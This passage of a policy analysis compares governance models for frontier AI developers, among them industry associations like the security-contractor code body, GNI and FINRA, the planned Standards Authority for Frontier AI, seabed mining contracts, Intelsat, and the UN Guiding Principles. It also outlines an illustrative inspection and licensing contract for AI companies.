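The association is a non-profit body under Swiss private law, so creating it did not require a treaty. Its twelve-member board has four directors each from governments, companies and civil society. If the board cannot reach consensus, a decision needs eight votes, including at least two from each group. The companies therefore cannot pass anything alone, but three of their four directors can block a decision. The few government members are mostly Western states, including the United States, Britain and Switzerland. China endorsed the Montreux Document but is not a member of the association.

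To become certified, a company first hires an accredited audit firm. The firm checks the company against a technical standard that the association recognises, such as ISO 18788, an international standard for managing security operations. Auditors read policies and training records, interview staff and visit sites. The company then gives the association further information about human rights, because the technical standards do not cover everything in the code.

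Certification mainly shows that a company has the right systems, such as a procedure for vetting guards. Because it cannot establish what a guard did at a remote checkpoint, the association also requires members to assess themselves each year, follows press reports and sends staff to places where members work.

Anyone who says a member has harmed them by breaking the code can complain to the association, which first checks whether the company's own complaints procedure is fair and accessible. It can then recommend changes or help the two sides talk, but it cannot order compensation. If a company refuses to fix a problem, the board can suspend or expel it. As in the Global Compact, it is easier to remove a company for missing paperwork than for abuse, and most suspensions and expulsions seem to have been for administrative failures, such as missing a self-assessment, a certification deadline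 or a fee.

### The customers that ask for membership

Membership matters because several large customers require it. The US State Department made membership a condition of bidding for its main contracts to protect diplomats. UN guidelines from 2012 on hiring armed security companies require that a company belong to the code. Switzerland went further and, since 2015, has legally required companies that provide security services abroad from Switzerland to adhere to the code.

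The US Department of Defense, which has hired far more armed contractors, requires them to meet a recognised technical standard but not to join the association. A contractor that works only for the department can therefore pass an audit without facing the association's complaints procedure or field visits. An AI association could have the same problem if governments accepted its certificates from companies that had not joined.

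The arrangement also fails when customers do not care whether a company has joined. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation that fought in Syria, Ukraine and several African countries, never joined, and its clients did not ask it to. AI developers have more respectable customers, but the US government's dispute with Anthropic showed that such customers may also want fewer restrictions on a product. The security code worked best with customers that had suffered from a contractor's misconduct, and since the summer of 2026 more governments have been in that position with AI.

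### What the Global Network Initiative audits

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) has the closest connection to AI companies. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo founded it in 2008 with human rights groups, academics and investors, after Yahoo gave Chinese authorities information that helped them imprison the journalist Shi Tao. Facebook, now Meta, joined in 2013. Companies hold half the seats on the board, and the other groups share the rest.

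GNI's principles cover freedom of expression and privacy, especially when a government demands that a company remove content or hand over data. A member should ask for the demand in writing, check its legal basis, interpret it narrowly and challenge it if it appears unlawful.

An independent assessor accredited by GNI's board reviews each company every few years. The assessor examines the company's policies and then a selection of real cases, such as a police request for a user's messages, to see whether staff followed the policies. The assessor reports to the board, which decides whether the company is making good-faith efforts to apply the principles and is improving over time.

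Outsiders see much less because the full reports stay confidential, which helps persuade companies to discuss difficult cases with the campaigners on the board. GNI publishes the board's conclusion on each company, general findings, and some examples, usually without naming the company or government. In the three rounds GNI reported between 2014 and 2020, the board found that every company it assessed was acting in good faith. This may reflect the kind of company that joins, but readers cannot tell how close any of them came to failing.

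Even the assessor may miss the most important cases. Companies can withhold legally privileged information, and secrecy laws can forbid them to discuss national security orders. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, left the Global Network Initiative in 2013, after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance. It said it could no longer vouch for companies that the government prevented from speaking openly. An AI auditor would face the same obstacle if a government classified a model's test results on biological or cyber weapons.

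OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies that mainly build AI models do not appear to have joined GNI. Its principles would suit part of their work, because people tell chatbots things that a government might want to know. But an assessment of how a company handles police requests does not cover how it tests models, so the membership of Google, Microsoft and Meta is not evidence that outsiders check their frontier AI.

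GNI takes part in debates on AI policy. In July 2026 it co-hosted a session at the UN in Geneva, where participants asked for agreed red lines and for developers to be required to keep their systems controllable, according to Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026). Only 17 of the 180 people at that day's wider programme came from industry.

### The case against these associations

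The harshest assessment of such bodies is *Not Fit-for-Purpose*, published in July 2020 by MSI Integrity, an American non-profit that had studied them for a decade. It examined 40 international multi-stakeholder bodies, including GNI and the security association, that set standards for companies in industries from palm oil and diamonds to clothing.

MSI Integrity concluded that the bodies had been useful for discussion and building trust, but had failed to protect people from abuse. Only about 13 per cent had representatives of the affected people, such as farm workers or villagers near a mine, on their governing boards. Many had narrow standards, their monitoring was poor at finding abuse, and their complaint procedures seldom gave victims an effective remedy. It also found little evidence that the bodies reduced abuse, and recommended that governments stop treating them as a substitute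 for regulation.

Defenders of these initiatives replied that most were never meant to replace the law, and that they operate where governments are unwilling or unable to enforce it. They also objected to judging 40 very different bodies together, since a forum for discussing oil payments and a scheme that inspects factories succeed or fail for different reasons.

The first reply accepts MSI Integrity's main recommendation, so the two sides disagree less than the report's title implies. The second reply is stronger, because MSI Integrity relied heavily on how the bodies were designed, and a lack of evidence that they worked does not prove that they failed. The chemical industry's experience with Responsible Care also suggests that outside monitoring can help. But supporters who want governments to rely on an association should have to show that it works, and few of them can do so.

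The affected people would be harder to identify for an AI association. Workers who label data are an easy case, but anyone could be the victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack. Giving seats to people already harmed, such as the operators of systems that AI agents have broken into, would at least bring in members with an interest in strict rules.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an association of their own. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States create a standards body under federal oversight. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once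 the body's tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before deployment in the US market.

The White House considered a similar plan, under which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises FINRA, would oversee the new body, but the plan stalled. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, and that the White House told the three developers to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

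On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports. Most of the details came from a leak reported nine days later. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* cited unnamed sources who said the companies intended to go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or in early 2027. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) gives its tentative name as the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

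The authority's planned work, as 李 describes it, would be to:

- support outside testing of models before release;
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- specify what companies must do to keep the voluntary promises they have already made;
- accredit independent auditors.

The working group had not decided whether the authority would test models itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some members of the group doubted that the center had the resources to test increasingly complex models.

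No board had been named by late September. Candidates for the leading posts included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump; Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser; and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) says the companies had approached Krishnan and Prabhakar, and 李 notes that they had not yet contacted everyone on the list. One possible scientific adviser was Beth Barnes of METR, who co-wrote its review of Anthropic's risk report. Another, Paul Christiano, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which would give him a conflict of interest when the authority assessed OpenAI.

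The rules on membership were also unsettled. The authority would set the benchmarks used to determine which models need evaluation. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be covered at first, but could be later if their models became capable enough. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The three founders could write tests that suit their own products or are too expensive for smaller rivals. An exemption for less capable models would protect most start-ups, but not a company that was about to catch up with the founders.

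### Why FINRA can discipline brokers

FINRA has power over brokers because the law makes it very hard to trade without joining. A firm that wants to deal in securities for the public must register with the SEC. Under the statute, as reproduced on govinfo, the registration takes effect only once the firm belongs to a registered securities association, or to a stock exchange if it trades only there, unless the SEC grants an exemption. For most firms FINRA is the only such association, so expulsion usually puts a broker out of business.

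The law also controls FINRA. According to govinfo, a registered association must be able to make its members obey both the securities laws and its own rules. The SEC approves most of FINRA's rule changes and hears appeals from the firms it punishes. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* explains that public governors must outnumber industry representatives on FINRA's board.

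FINRA uses its powers often. A law firm counted 431 disciplinary actions in 2025, with $75 million in fines (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). FINRA has expelled the brokerage firm Reid & Rudiger and fined the Swiss bank UBS's American brokerage $20 million over money-laundering controls (FINRA, *News Releases & Statements*).

Critics think FINRA is still too gentle with the firms that fund it. In *A FINRA for AI?*, Kahn (2026) quotes Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement, as saying that some larger brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", but labelled none in the first year. A consulting firm that works with securities lawyers identified at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. If FINRA has these problems even with a public supervisor, an industry-funded AI body without one would probably have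 worse problems.

The table compares the AI plan, as it stood in late September 2026, with the older associations.

| | Security code association | Global Network Initiative | FINRA | Planned AI authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who governs it | Governments, companies and civil society, with equal seats | Companies and outsiders, half each | A board with more public than industry governors | Not settled |
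| Who checks members | Accredited audit firms and the association's staff | Accredited assessors, then the board | FINRA's own examiners | Outside auditors, perhaps also its own testers |
| What outsiders see | Members' status and general findings | Conclusions, but not full reports | Disciplinary decisions | Not settled |
| What a company loses by leaving | Some government and UN contracts | Some reputation | In most cases, the right to trade with the public | Probably only some reputation |
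| Public supervisor | None, though governments sit on the board | None | SEC | None planned |

### What could replace the legal condition

FINRA has power because brokers must by law belong to it to do business. The AI authority has no equivalent requirement, so if it expelled OpenAI, OpenAI could release its next model the same day. The authority's budget would also be fragile. Brokers must pay FINRA's fees to stay in business, but a developer that disliked an AI audit could withdraw its money along with its membership. With only three founders, the loss of one could take away a large share of the authority's funding.

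Under the second stage of Hassabis's proposal, a model would have needed to pass the tests to enter the US market, which would have supplied the missing condition. By September, the companies were planning a version without this stage or the federal supervisor. Kahn reports that Yoshua Bengio had already asked in July for a clear timetable for moving from voluntary to compulsory testing.

Anthropic also wants a stronger arrangement than the one it is helping to build. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for a federal agency with power to block unsafe models, like the one that regulates aviation, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that on 30 November Amodei asked for laws under which government-approved tests and outside audits could stop a model's deployment.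 This makes it less likely that Anthropic sees the authority as a way to avoid regulation. But other companies, or a government that did not want to legislate, could still use an incomplete association for that purpose.

Even without a new law, the White House accord could give the authority some work, because the accord does not specify who may audit the signatories or what the auditors should test. The authority plans to answer both questions. National Law Review notes that the signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. But Meta, which signed the accord, rejects industry-wide coordination on safety and prefers to leave each company responsible for its own products. The companies must also appoint their auditors by the end of 2026, perhaps before the authority exists to accredit any.

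State law may create more demand for accredited auditors. Tam writes in *United States* that Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, while several bills in Congress would introduce them nationally. A legislature could also accept audits only from firms that a supervised body had approved. This would give that body influence over developers that had never joined it, so it would be important that the developers did not control its decisions.

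The Council on Foreign Relations article suggests limiting that control by having companies pay for shared testing equipment, while only neutral funders pay for deciding what counts as safe. It compares industry funding with that of the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated. Evaluators would still need a guaranteed right of access, because companies currently grant access one release at a time.

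Competition law is another reason to want a public supervisor. Competitors that agree to delay their models may be acting for safety, but they are also limiting what customers can buy. American courts have shielded some rules of securities self-regulators from competition claims because the SEC supervises those regulators. A purely private AI authority could not count on that protection, so its lawyers would probably be wary of the strictest measures, such as the coordinated slowdown that Hassabis said a federally overseen body might arrange.

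The authority would have trouble gaining acceptance outside the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations article predicts that allies in Europe and Asia will be reluctant to let an American, industry-funded body set international standards. China has even less reason to accept it, and TechCentral points out that Hassabis does not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models. A condition on access to the US market would affect Chinese developers that wanted American customers, but it would not cover models used only in China or by its armed forces.

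The security association offers a better design for an international version because governments and civil society hold two-thirds of the board and the companies cannot act alone. Chinese and American officials could both serve as government directors. Governments would also need to refuse to buy from developers without a certificate. The State Department could do this with security guards because many companies competed for its contracts. A government has fewer alternatives when only two or three developers offer the most capable models, so it would have to be willing to use a weaker one.

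## Contracts that companies sign under a treaty

A contract is harder for a company to leave than an association, whose rules can stop applying the day the company quits. Under two treaties, one on seabed mining and one on satellites, companies have signed contracts that gave them international duties enforceable by a court or tribunal.

In both cases, states first agreed on a treaty that created an international body and put it in charge of something companies wanted, such as a mining site or a satellite network. To get access, a company signed a separate contract and accepted duties in return. Like the Iranian oil concession of 1933, this contract was not a treaty, and signing it did not make the company a party to the states' treaty. But states could use the treaty to support the contract, for example by letting both sides go to a court.

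### How a mining company gets a site

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, in force since 1994, makes the seabed beyond national jurisdiction the common heritage of humankind. The International Seabed Authority administers this seabed, and 21 contractors explore it, many of them looking for nodules, which are lumps of rock rich in nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. According to *Case concerning an inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026), an order by judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, a contractor gains no independent title to these minerals and may do only what the convention, the Authority's rules and its contract allow.

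A company first needs a sponsoring state that is a member of the convention. This state vouches for the company and must supervise it. The company must have that state's nationality, or the state or its nationals must control it. The company then pays a $500,000 fee and submits a plan of work. The Authority's Legal and Technical Commission, a group of experts, checks the company's finances and technical ability and advises the Council, which has 36 member states. The Council can reject a favourable recommendation only by a two-thirds majority that also includes a majority in each of the Council's voting groups.

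A successful applicant signs a contract that gives it the exclusive right to explore a site for fifteen years, and the Council can extend the contract by up to five years at a time. Applicants must normally propose an area large enough for two mines. The Authority keeps half of it for developing countries or for a mining enterprise of its own.

All the contracts contain the same standard clauses. A contractor must report every year, study the local environment, train people from developing countries and allow inspectors aboard its ships. The Authority can warn a contractor or fine it in proportion to the breach. For serious, persistent and wilful violations, it can suspend or end the contract. Except in an emergency, the Authority cannot carry out a penalty until the contractor has had a reasonable chance to use its legal remedies.

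Either side can take a dispute to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, made up of eleven of the tribunal's judges, or ask for commercial arbitration on what the contract means. The Chamber cannot overrule the Authority's discretionary decisions. Even so, a mining company can sue an international body in its own name before an international court, while the oil company in the Iranian case had to rely on Britain to sue on its behalf.

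### What a sponsoring state must do

Nauru, a Pacific island state that now calls itself Naoero, wanted to sponsor a mining company but worried that an accident could cost more than it could pay. At its suggestion, the Authority's Council asked the Chamber for an advisory opinion on the obligations and liability of sponsoring states, which the Chamber gave in February 2011.

The judges held that a sponsor has some duties of its own. It must help the Authority, apply a precautionary approach, see that the company assesses the environmental impact of its work, and let victims claim compensation in its courts. It must also exercise due diligence, which means taking reasonable steps to make the company comply. The sponsor does not guarantee that the company will comply, but its steps must include passing laws and having officials enforce them. The judges said that a contract between the sponsor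 and the company could not replace those laws, and that riskier activities call for more diligence.

A sponsor is liable for damage only if it breached one of its duties and the breach caused the damage. Otherwise the company alone is liable. If the company cannot pay and the sponsor met its duties, the victims may get nothing. The judges suggested a trust fund could cover such cases.

The judges also held that rich and poor sponsors generally have the same obligations. They were concerned that companies would otherwise register in countries with weak rules, which they called "sponsoring States of convenience".

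If similar rules covered AI and an American developer's agent damaged a hospital's computer systems, the developer would owe compensation. The United States would owe it only if neglecting its own duties had led to the damage. The White House accord of September 2026 would be a poor defence, because companies' voluntary promises are not laws. A country that had passed and enforced a law on monitoring AI agents would probably owe nothing for the same damage.

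### The Metals Company turns to the United States

In July 2011, five months after the opinion, Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI) signed an exploration contract with the Authority, with Nauru as its sponsor. NORI now belongs to The Metals Company, a Canadian firm.

By 2025 the Authority had not finished its rules for commercial mining, so contractors could explore but not mine. That April, President Trump ordered American agencies to speed up permits for mining in international waters. The United States has never joined the convention. Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026) explains that the country claims the right, under a 1980 law, to license its citizens to mine in those waters as a freedom of the high seas. Scoop's *Nauru, Metals Company revise deep sea mining agreement* reports that in June 2025 The Metals Company dropped its plan to ask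 the Authority for a mining licence and said it would apply only in the United States.

The American law is open only to US citizens and companies, so the applicant is a subsidiary, TMC USA. The Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) reports that the US ocean agency, NOAA, began letting companies apply for exploration and mining together in January 2026, and that TMC USA did so the next day for about 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific seabed. Part of this overlaps with areas where its sister companies from Nauru and Tonga have exploration contracts with the Authority. One corporate group therefore held exclusive rights from an international body while asking a country outside the treaty for rights to some of the same seabed.

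The Authority's Council had ordered an inquiry into contractors' compliance in July 2025. All 21 contractors replied that they knew of nothing that put them at risk of a breach, and NORI added that the inquiry was unlawful. In March 2026 the Authority asked NORI whether it had contributed, directly or indirectly, to anyone appropriating the seabed outside the convention, and whether it had shared its exploration data. NORI asked for the legal basis of these questions, and in June it sued.

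This lawsuit and a parallel one by the Tongan company were the first by any contractor against the Authority in the Chamber. On 18 July the judges unanimously ordered the Authority to follow due process, explain its questions and give NORI a reasonable time to answer. According to ITLOS's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026), the judges accepted that they could not review the Authority's discretion, but treated fair procedure as a separate matter. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case* (2026) notes that they did not suspend the inquiry. The order is temporary, and the judges have not yet decided whether the Authority treated NORI unfairly.

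NORI's contract was due to expire on 22 July, and the Council extended it for five years. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports that the Authority found NORI had met all the criteria for renewal. The Authority had promised the Chamber that it would keep the extension separate from the inquiry, so it renewed NORI's exclusive rights while still investigating whether NORI was helping others to bypass the Authority.

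Nauru's involvement tests the 2011 opinion. Nauru took part in the hearing as NORI's sponsor, and the Pacific news service PINA reports that Nauru's priority is to protect that role. Greenpeace, which campaigns against deep-sea mining, argues that the revised sponsorship agreement Nauru and NORI made in May 2025 shows NORI was already preparing for mining outside the convention. A small country that hopes to earn money from a mine has little reason to supervise the mining company strictly, even if its legal duties are the same as Germany's.

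The United States had not issued a mining permit by early December 2026. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) describes a ruling expected by mid-December as a decision on the exploration licence and mining permit. But according to The Metals Company's *TMC Provides Third Quarter 2026 Corporate Update* (2026), NOAA will decide only whether to certify the application. Certification would confirm that the company has the money and technology it needs and that its plan meets the legal requirements. The company expects to receive the permit before its mining equipment is ready in late 2027.

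Two conservation groups are also suing NOAA over its certification of TMC USA's exploration application. They say the agency published none of the relevant documents (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026).

The Metals Company has not fully escaped the treaty. It went to court to protect its contract under the treaty, which suggests that an American permit would not give it everything it needs. The contract may be insurance in case other countries do not recognise an American permit. The company also depends for its mining ship on Allseas, a Swiss-Dutch firm whose two home countries belong to the convention. IISD, a research institute that reports on environmental talks, notes that the Authority's members unanimously support its exclusive mandate. But three other companies have applied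 for American exploration licences, and the Authority has not stopped any of them.

### How Intelsat made companies into co-owners

A seabed contractor signs a contract with an international body. Under the Intelsat agreements, telecoms entities became part-owners of one.

Most of this history comes from Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). In 1962 the US Congress set up Comsat, a private company, to build a global satellite system with other countries. Telephone and telegraph companies could own half its shares and the public the other half, and the president appointed three of its fifteen directors. In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries signed interim agreements creating Intelsat. It launched its first satellite a year later and reached every continent by 1969.

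Intelsat's permanent agreements took effect in 1973. States joined the treaty, and each either signed a separate operating agreement or designated a telecoms entity to sign it. Comsat signed for the United States, and in many other countries the signatory was a state telephone monopoly. A signatory had to pay for the satellite capacity it used and contribute capital, and its investment share depended on how much it used the system. In return, it received a share of the profits and access to Intelsat's technology.

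Votes also depended on use. At first the members estimated this from international telephone traffic, which gave Comsat 60.1 per cent of the votes. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed Comsat's votes plus another 12.5 percentage points. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 per cent between them, so even if all three sided with Comsat, it still needed some European votes.

If the members had not agreed after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points for decisions on budgets, contracts, launches and the satellites. Comsat's three non-European partners could supply exactly 8.5 points, so a united Europe could delay a launch contract for two months but could not block it. Comsat could block any important decision at any time. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously.

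The Americans got these terms by promising to renegotiate, and the permanent agreements were less favourable to them. Comsat's share of the votes could no longer exceed 40 per cent, and it gradually lost the job of managing the system. Each state had one vote in the Assembly of Parties, which dealt with general policy. The signatories had their own meeting. A Board of Governors took the main business decisions, and its seats depended on investment, so small countries had little say over which satellites to buy.

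Intelsat lost its hold over its members as they found alternatives in national satellites in the 1970s, regional systems in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. It had to cut its prices in rich countries to compete, and because its rules prohibited price discrimination, it had to cut them in poor countries too. The American government also lost much of its interest in using satellites to win over developing countries when the Cold War ended. In 2001 the members turned the business into a private company and kept a small treaty organisation to monitor the company's public service obligations.

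### Forethought's proposal for advanced AI

Forethought, a research group, suggests Intelsat as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as AI that can match the most capable people at practically any economically valuable mental work.

Its case is that Intelsat quickly developed a technology of great commercial and strategic value. The United States could have built a system alone but gained goodwill by sharing it, while its allies gained technology and influence they could not have obtained otherwise. For AGI, a few allies could start with an interim agreement that gave the United States most of the votes but required some support from other members for important decisions. The project could hire companies by competitive tender, as Intelsat did for its satellites. More countries could join later, perhaps with less access to the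 technology.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* is a later and more detailed proposal that includes draft treaty text. Its author thinks most of the benefit would come from giving the project a monopoly on developing AGI while making it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, and members would ban frontier training outside the project.

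Such a monopoly would be much harder to create for AI than it was for satellites. In the early 1960s, AT&T, then the dominant American telephone company, wanted its own international system, but the US government intervened before AT&T had built one. About a dozen companies already train frontier models, and their investors expect to profit. Governments would have to persuade these companies to join, buy them out or force them to stop. OpenAI might accept a role like Comsat's, but Anthropic and Google would be very unlikely to agree to become its subcontractors.

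Military uses are another obstacle. Export rules made it hard for Intelsat to obtain technical information from American military systems, and AGI would matter far more to armed forces than satellites did. Forethought suggests limiting membership to close allies such as the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of five English-speaking countries. This would make it easier to share secrets but would leave out China, and with it about half the companies such a treaty most needs to cover. Forethought acknowledges that including China could reduce racing and the risk of war.

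A commenter on an online copy of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* doubts that a multilateral project could stop the technology from spreading, and thinks this alone might make the idea undesirable. The concern is reasonable, since every additional member means more people who could leak or steal model weights. However, several competing companies also give thieves several targets, and Wang and colleagues found little public evidence that most of those companies protect their weights well. A single multilateral project with strict security might protect weights better than the present arrangement, even if it protected them less well than a single national project would.

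The American government's hostility to global AI governance is a smaller obstacle than it seems. Within a month of the 1962 law, the Americans had decided to keep the UN and developing countries out of the Intelsat talks, partly because they expected those countries to demand one vote each. A small group under American leadership is quite different from the bodies that Kratsios rejected at the Security Council. But American negotiators today could look at what happened to Comsat's share of the votes and refuse to promise a second round of talks.

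Forethought leaves open whether governments should centralise AGI development. An alternative would be to leave development to companies, open their shares to investors in many countries, and add international rules where governments can agree. This would be quicker to set up, but shareholders who want profits might not want slower releases. For the next few years, Intelsat's division between a treaty for states and an operating agreement for companies is probably more useful than the idea of a single project, because governments could use that division to regulate developers that remain independent.

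### An outline of an AI contract

The table adapts the seabed contract to a frontier AI developer. The periods and deadlines are only illustrations.

| Clause | Seabed contract | Possible AI contract |
|---|---|---|
| Right granted | Exclusive exploration of one site for fifteen years | Permission to sell frontier models in all member states for three years, open to every developer that qualifies |
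| Who owes the duties | The company that signs | The signatory, its parent and all companies under common control |
| Tests | Studies of the environment, and an impact assessment for riskier work | Tests for dangerous capabilities before a model's first internal use and again before release, by evaluators the body has accredited |
| Reports | Every year, with more on request | When the developer starts using a more capable model, and within five days of discovering a serious incident |
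| Inspection | Inspectors may board ships and installations | Inspectors may read test records and incident logs, question staff and run their own tests |
| Penalties | Warnings, fines, suspension and termination, usually after legal remedies | The same, plus a power to pause a model at once, with a court hearing within two weeks |
| Sponsor | A member state that must supervise the company by law | The home state, which must also let inspectors in |
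| Compensation | The company pays; the sponsor pays only for its own failures | The same, with compulsory insurance and a fund for damage that neither covers |
| Disputes | The Seabed Disputes Chamber or commercial arbitration | A standing chamber with technical advisers |

The clause on related companies addresses a problem that arose with The Metals Company. The Authority's contract is with one subsidiary, NORI, but a different subsidiary is applying for the American permit, so the Authority has to prove that NORI contributed to what its sister company did. An AI developer could just as easily sign through one subsidiary and train its models in another.

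An AI body would also need to act faster than the Seabed Authority. The Chamber took 43 days to issue a temporary order in NORI's case and has yet to give a final judgment. Such delays matter little under a fifteen-year contract, but a developer that could keep selling a model until it had exhausted its legal remedies might replace the model before the case ended. If it had published the weights, a later penalty would not bring them back. The body therefore needs the power to pause a model before any dispute is resolved. Because a mistaken pause could cost the developer a lot of money, the contract should also guarantee a quick hearing and compensation if the body acted without good reason.

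Inspection depends most on the sponsoring state. An international inspector can reach a ship on the high seas, but a developer's records are in offices and data centres under national law. The United States would have to pass a law admitting inspectors to OpenAI, and China would have to do the same for DeepSeek. Each would want assurances that inspectors would not pass what they learned to the other. An inspection team could leave out nationals of the rival country and examine models on the developer's own machines, so that no weights left the building. Some military work would probably remain off limits, and the contract should state this openly, because a certificate covering only civilian models could otherwise mislead the developer's customers.

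### What a developer would be signing for

The largest gap in the outline is the right that the contract would grant, because no international body yet has anything that an AI developer must get from it. If OpenAI signed this contract with the UN today, it would become subject to inspections and fines in exchange for a permission it does not need.

States would have to create the right by closing their markets to developers without a contract. They might also control supplies, as Belfield (2024) suggests in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, by making access to advanced chips conditional on certified regulation. A body like Intelsat could instead own data centres and rent them out on safety conditions. That might attract smaller developers and universities, but the leading companies, which most need oversight, would have the least reason to sign because they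 have their own computing power or long contracts for it.

Even a right that states had created could lose its force if a powerful country stayed out of the treaty. The Metals Company had to set up an American subsidiary to use American law. Most frontier developers would not need to do this, because they are already based in the United States or China. If either country refused to join, its developers would be outside the treaty from the start. They could train and use models at home without a contract and would need one only to sell in member states.

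Members would still have some influence over those developers, just as Switzerland and the Netherlands have some over the company that supplies The Metals Company's ship. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, whose machines the most advanced chip factories need. But members would have to agree on the conditions early. The Seabed Authority was still negotiating its mining rules three decades after the convention took effect, which gave a company that wanted to mine a strong reason to look for another regulator.

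## Standards and laws that reach companies without their consent

Governments can adopt standards for all companies and pass laws to carry out treaties. Both apply to a developer whether or not it agrees to them, unlike pledges, associations and contracts. The UN and the OECD both have standards of this kind, but neither can enforce them. Treaties can lead to enforceable law, but only in the countries that join.

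### The UN Guiding Principles

The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in June 2011. John Ruggie, who had earlier helped design the Global Compact, drafted them after governments rejected a set of UN norms for companies. The 31 principles cover states' duty to protect people from abuse by companies, companies' responsibility to respect human rights, and victims' access to a remedy.

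Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, every company has a responsibility to respect human rights, whatever its size and wherever it operates, even if local law requires less. This responsibility applies to OpenAI and DeepSeek whether or not they have agreed to it. But John Ruggie, who drafted the principles, based it on society's basic expectations, and the principles are soft law, which is not legally binding. A victim who wants to sue a company therefore still needs a national law to rely on.

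The principles mainly expect companies to carry out due diligence. A company should assess how it harms or might harm people's rights, act on what it finds, check whether the action worked, and tell the public what it is doing. How it should respond to a particular harm depends on how it was involved. If a developer's own agent exposed patients' records, the developer would have caused the harm and should stop it and help to put it right. If the developer released a model with weak safeguards and a criminal used it to attack a hospital, the developer would arguably have contributed to the harm and should do much the same. If a distant supplier mistreated the workers who label its data, the developer might only be linked to the abuse, and should use whatever influence it has over that supplier.

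Due diligence is more demanding than a general promise to respect human rights, because a company has to look for harm before it happens. A developer that never checked whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon would find it hard to claim to have done due diligence. However, the principles do not specify which tests to run or what result should stop a release, and no UN body rules on whether a company has done enough. A UN working group of five experts can write to a company about an allegation and publish the letter, but the company does not have to reply.

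### From principles to AI products

In 2019 the UN human rights office began its B-Tech project to work out what the Guiding Principles mean for technology companies. Google, Meta and Microsoft have taken part in its discussions. In 2023 B-Tech published an overview of the human rights that generative AI could harm, including privacy, equality and freedom from physical harm.

On 8 July 2026 B-Tech launched a programme on AI product design with Business for Social Responsibility, a non-profit that advises companies. According to the Global Network Initiative, the programme will produce due diligence tools for the teams that build AI products and help campaign groups take part in the design stage. The organisers plan to release a practical guide in early 2027. People at the launch wanted companies to write human rights requirements into a product's technical specifications, so that engineers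 would have to deal with them.

The programme concentrates on products that companies make by customising a general-purpose model. It would cover a recruitment tool that a small company builds on another company's model, but not how the other company trained and tested that model. The small company may be unable to discover a dangerous flaw in the model. At another B-Tech session that day, participants noted that start-ups often depend on large technology companies for models, data and computing power, and lack the resources for their own due diligence.

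Most large technology companies have made little visible progress on AI accountability. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall* assessed 200 of them. Seventy-seven, or 38 per cent, had published AI principles. Only nine did so for the first time in 2025, down from 19 the year before. Twenty-four explained how they govern AI internally, and none showed that it had comprehensively assessed how its AI systems affect human rights. Microsoft came closest by commissioning an assessment of technology it licenses to law enforcement agencies.

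In 2024 the Alliance found 16 companies with some kind of human rights assessment. It has since made its criteria stricter, so the drop to zero does not mean that companies stopped doing assessments. Some may also keep their assessments private, although under the Guiding Principles companies should communicate how they deal with harm. The 200 companies include chipmakers, telecoms operators and firms such as Spotify and Uber, so the totals reflect the technology industry as a whole better than they reflect frontier developers.

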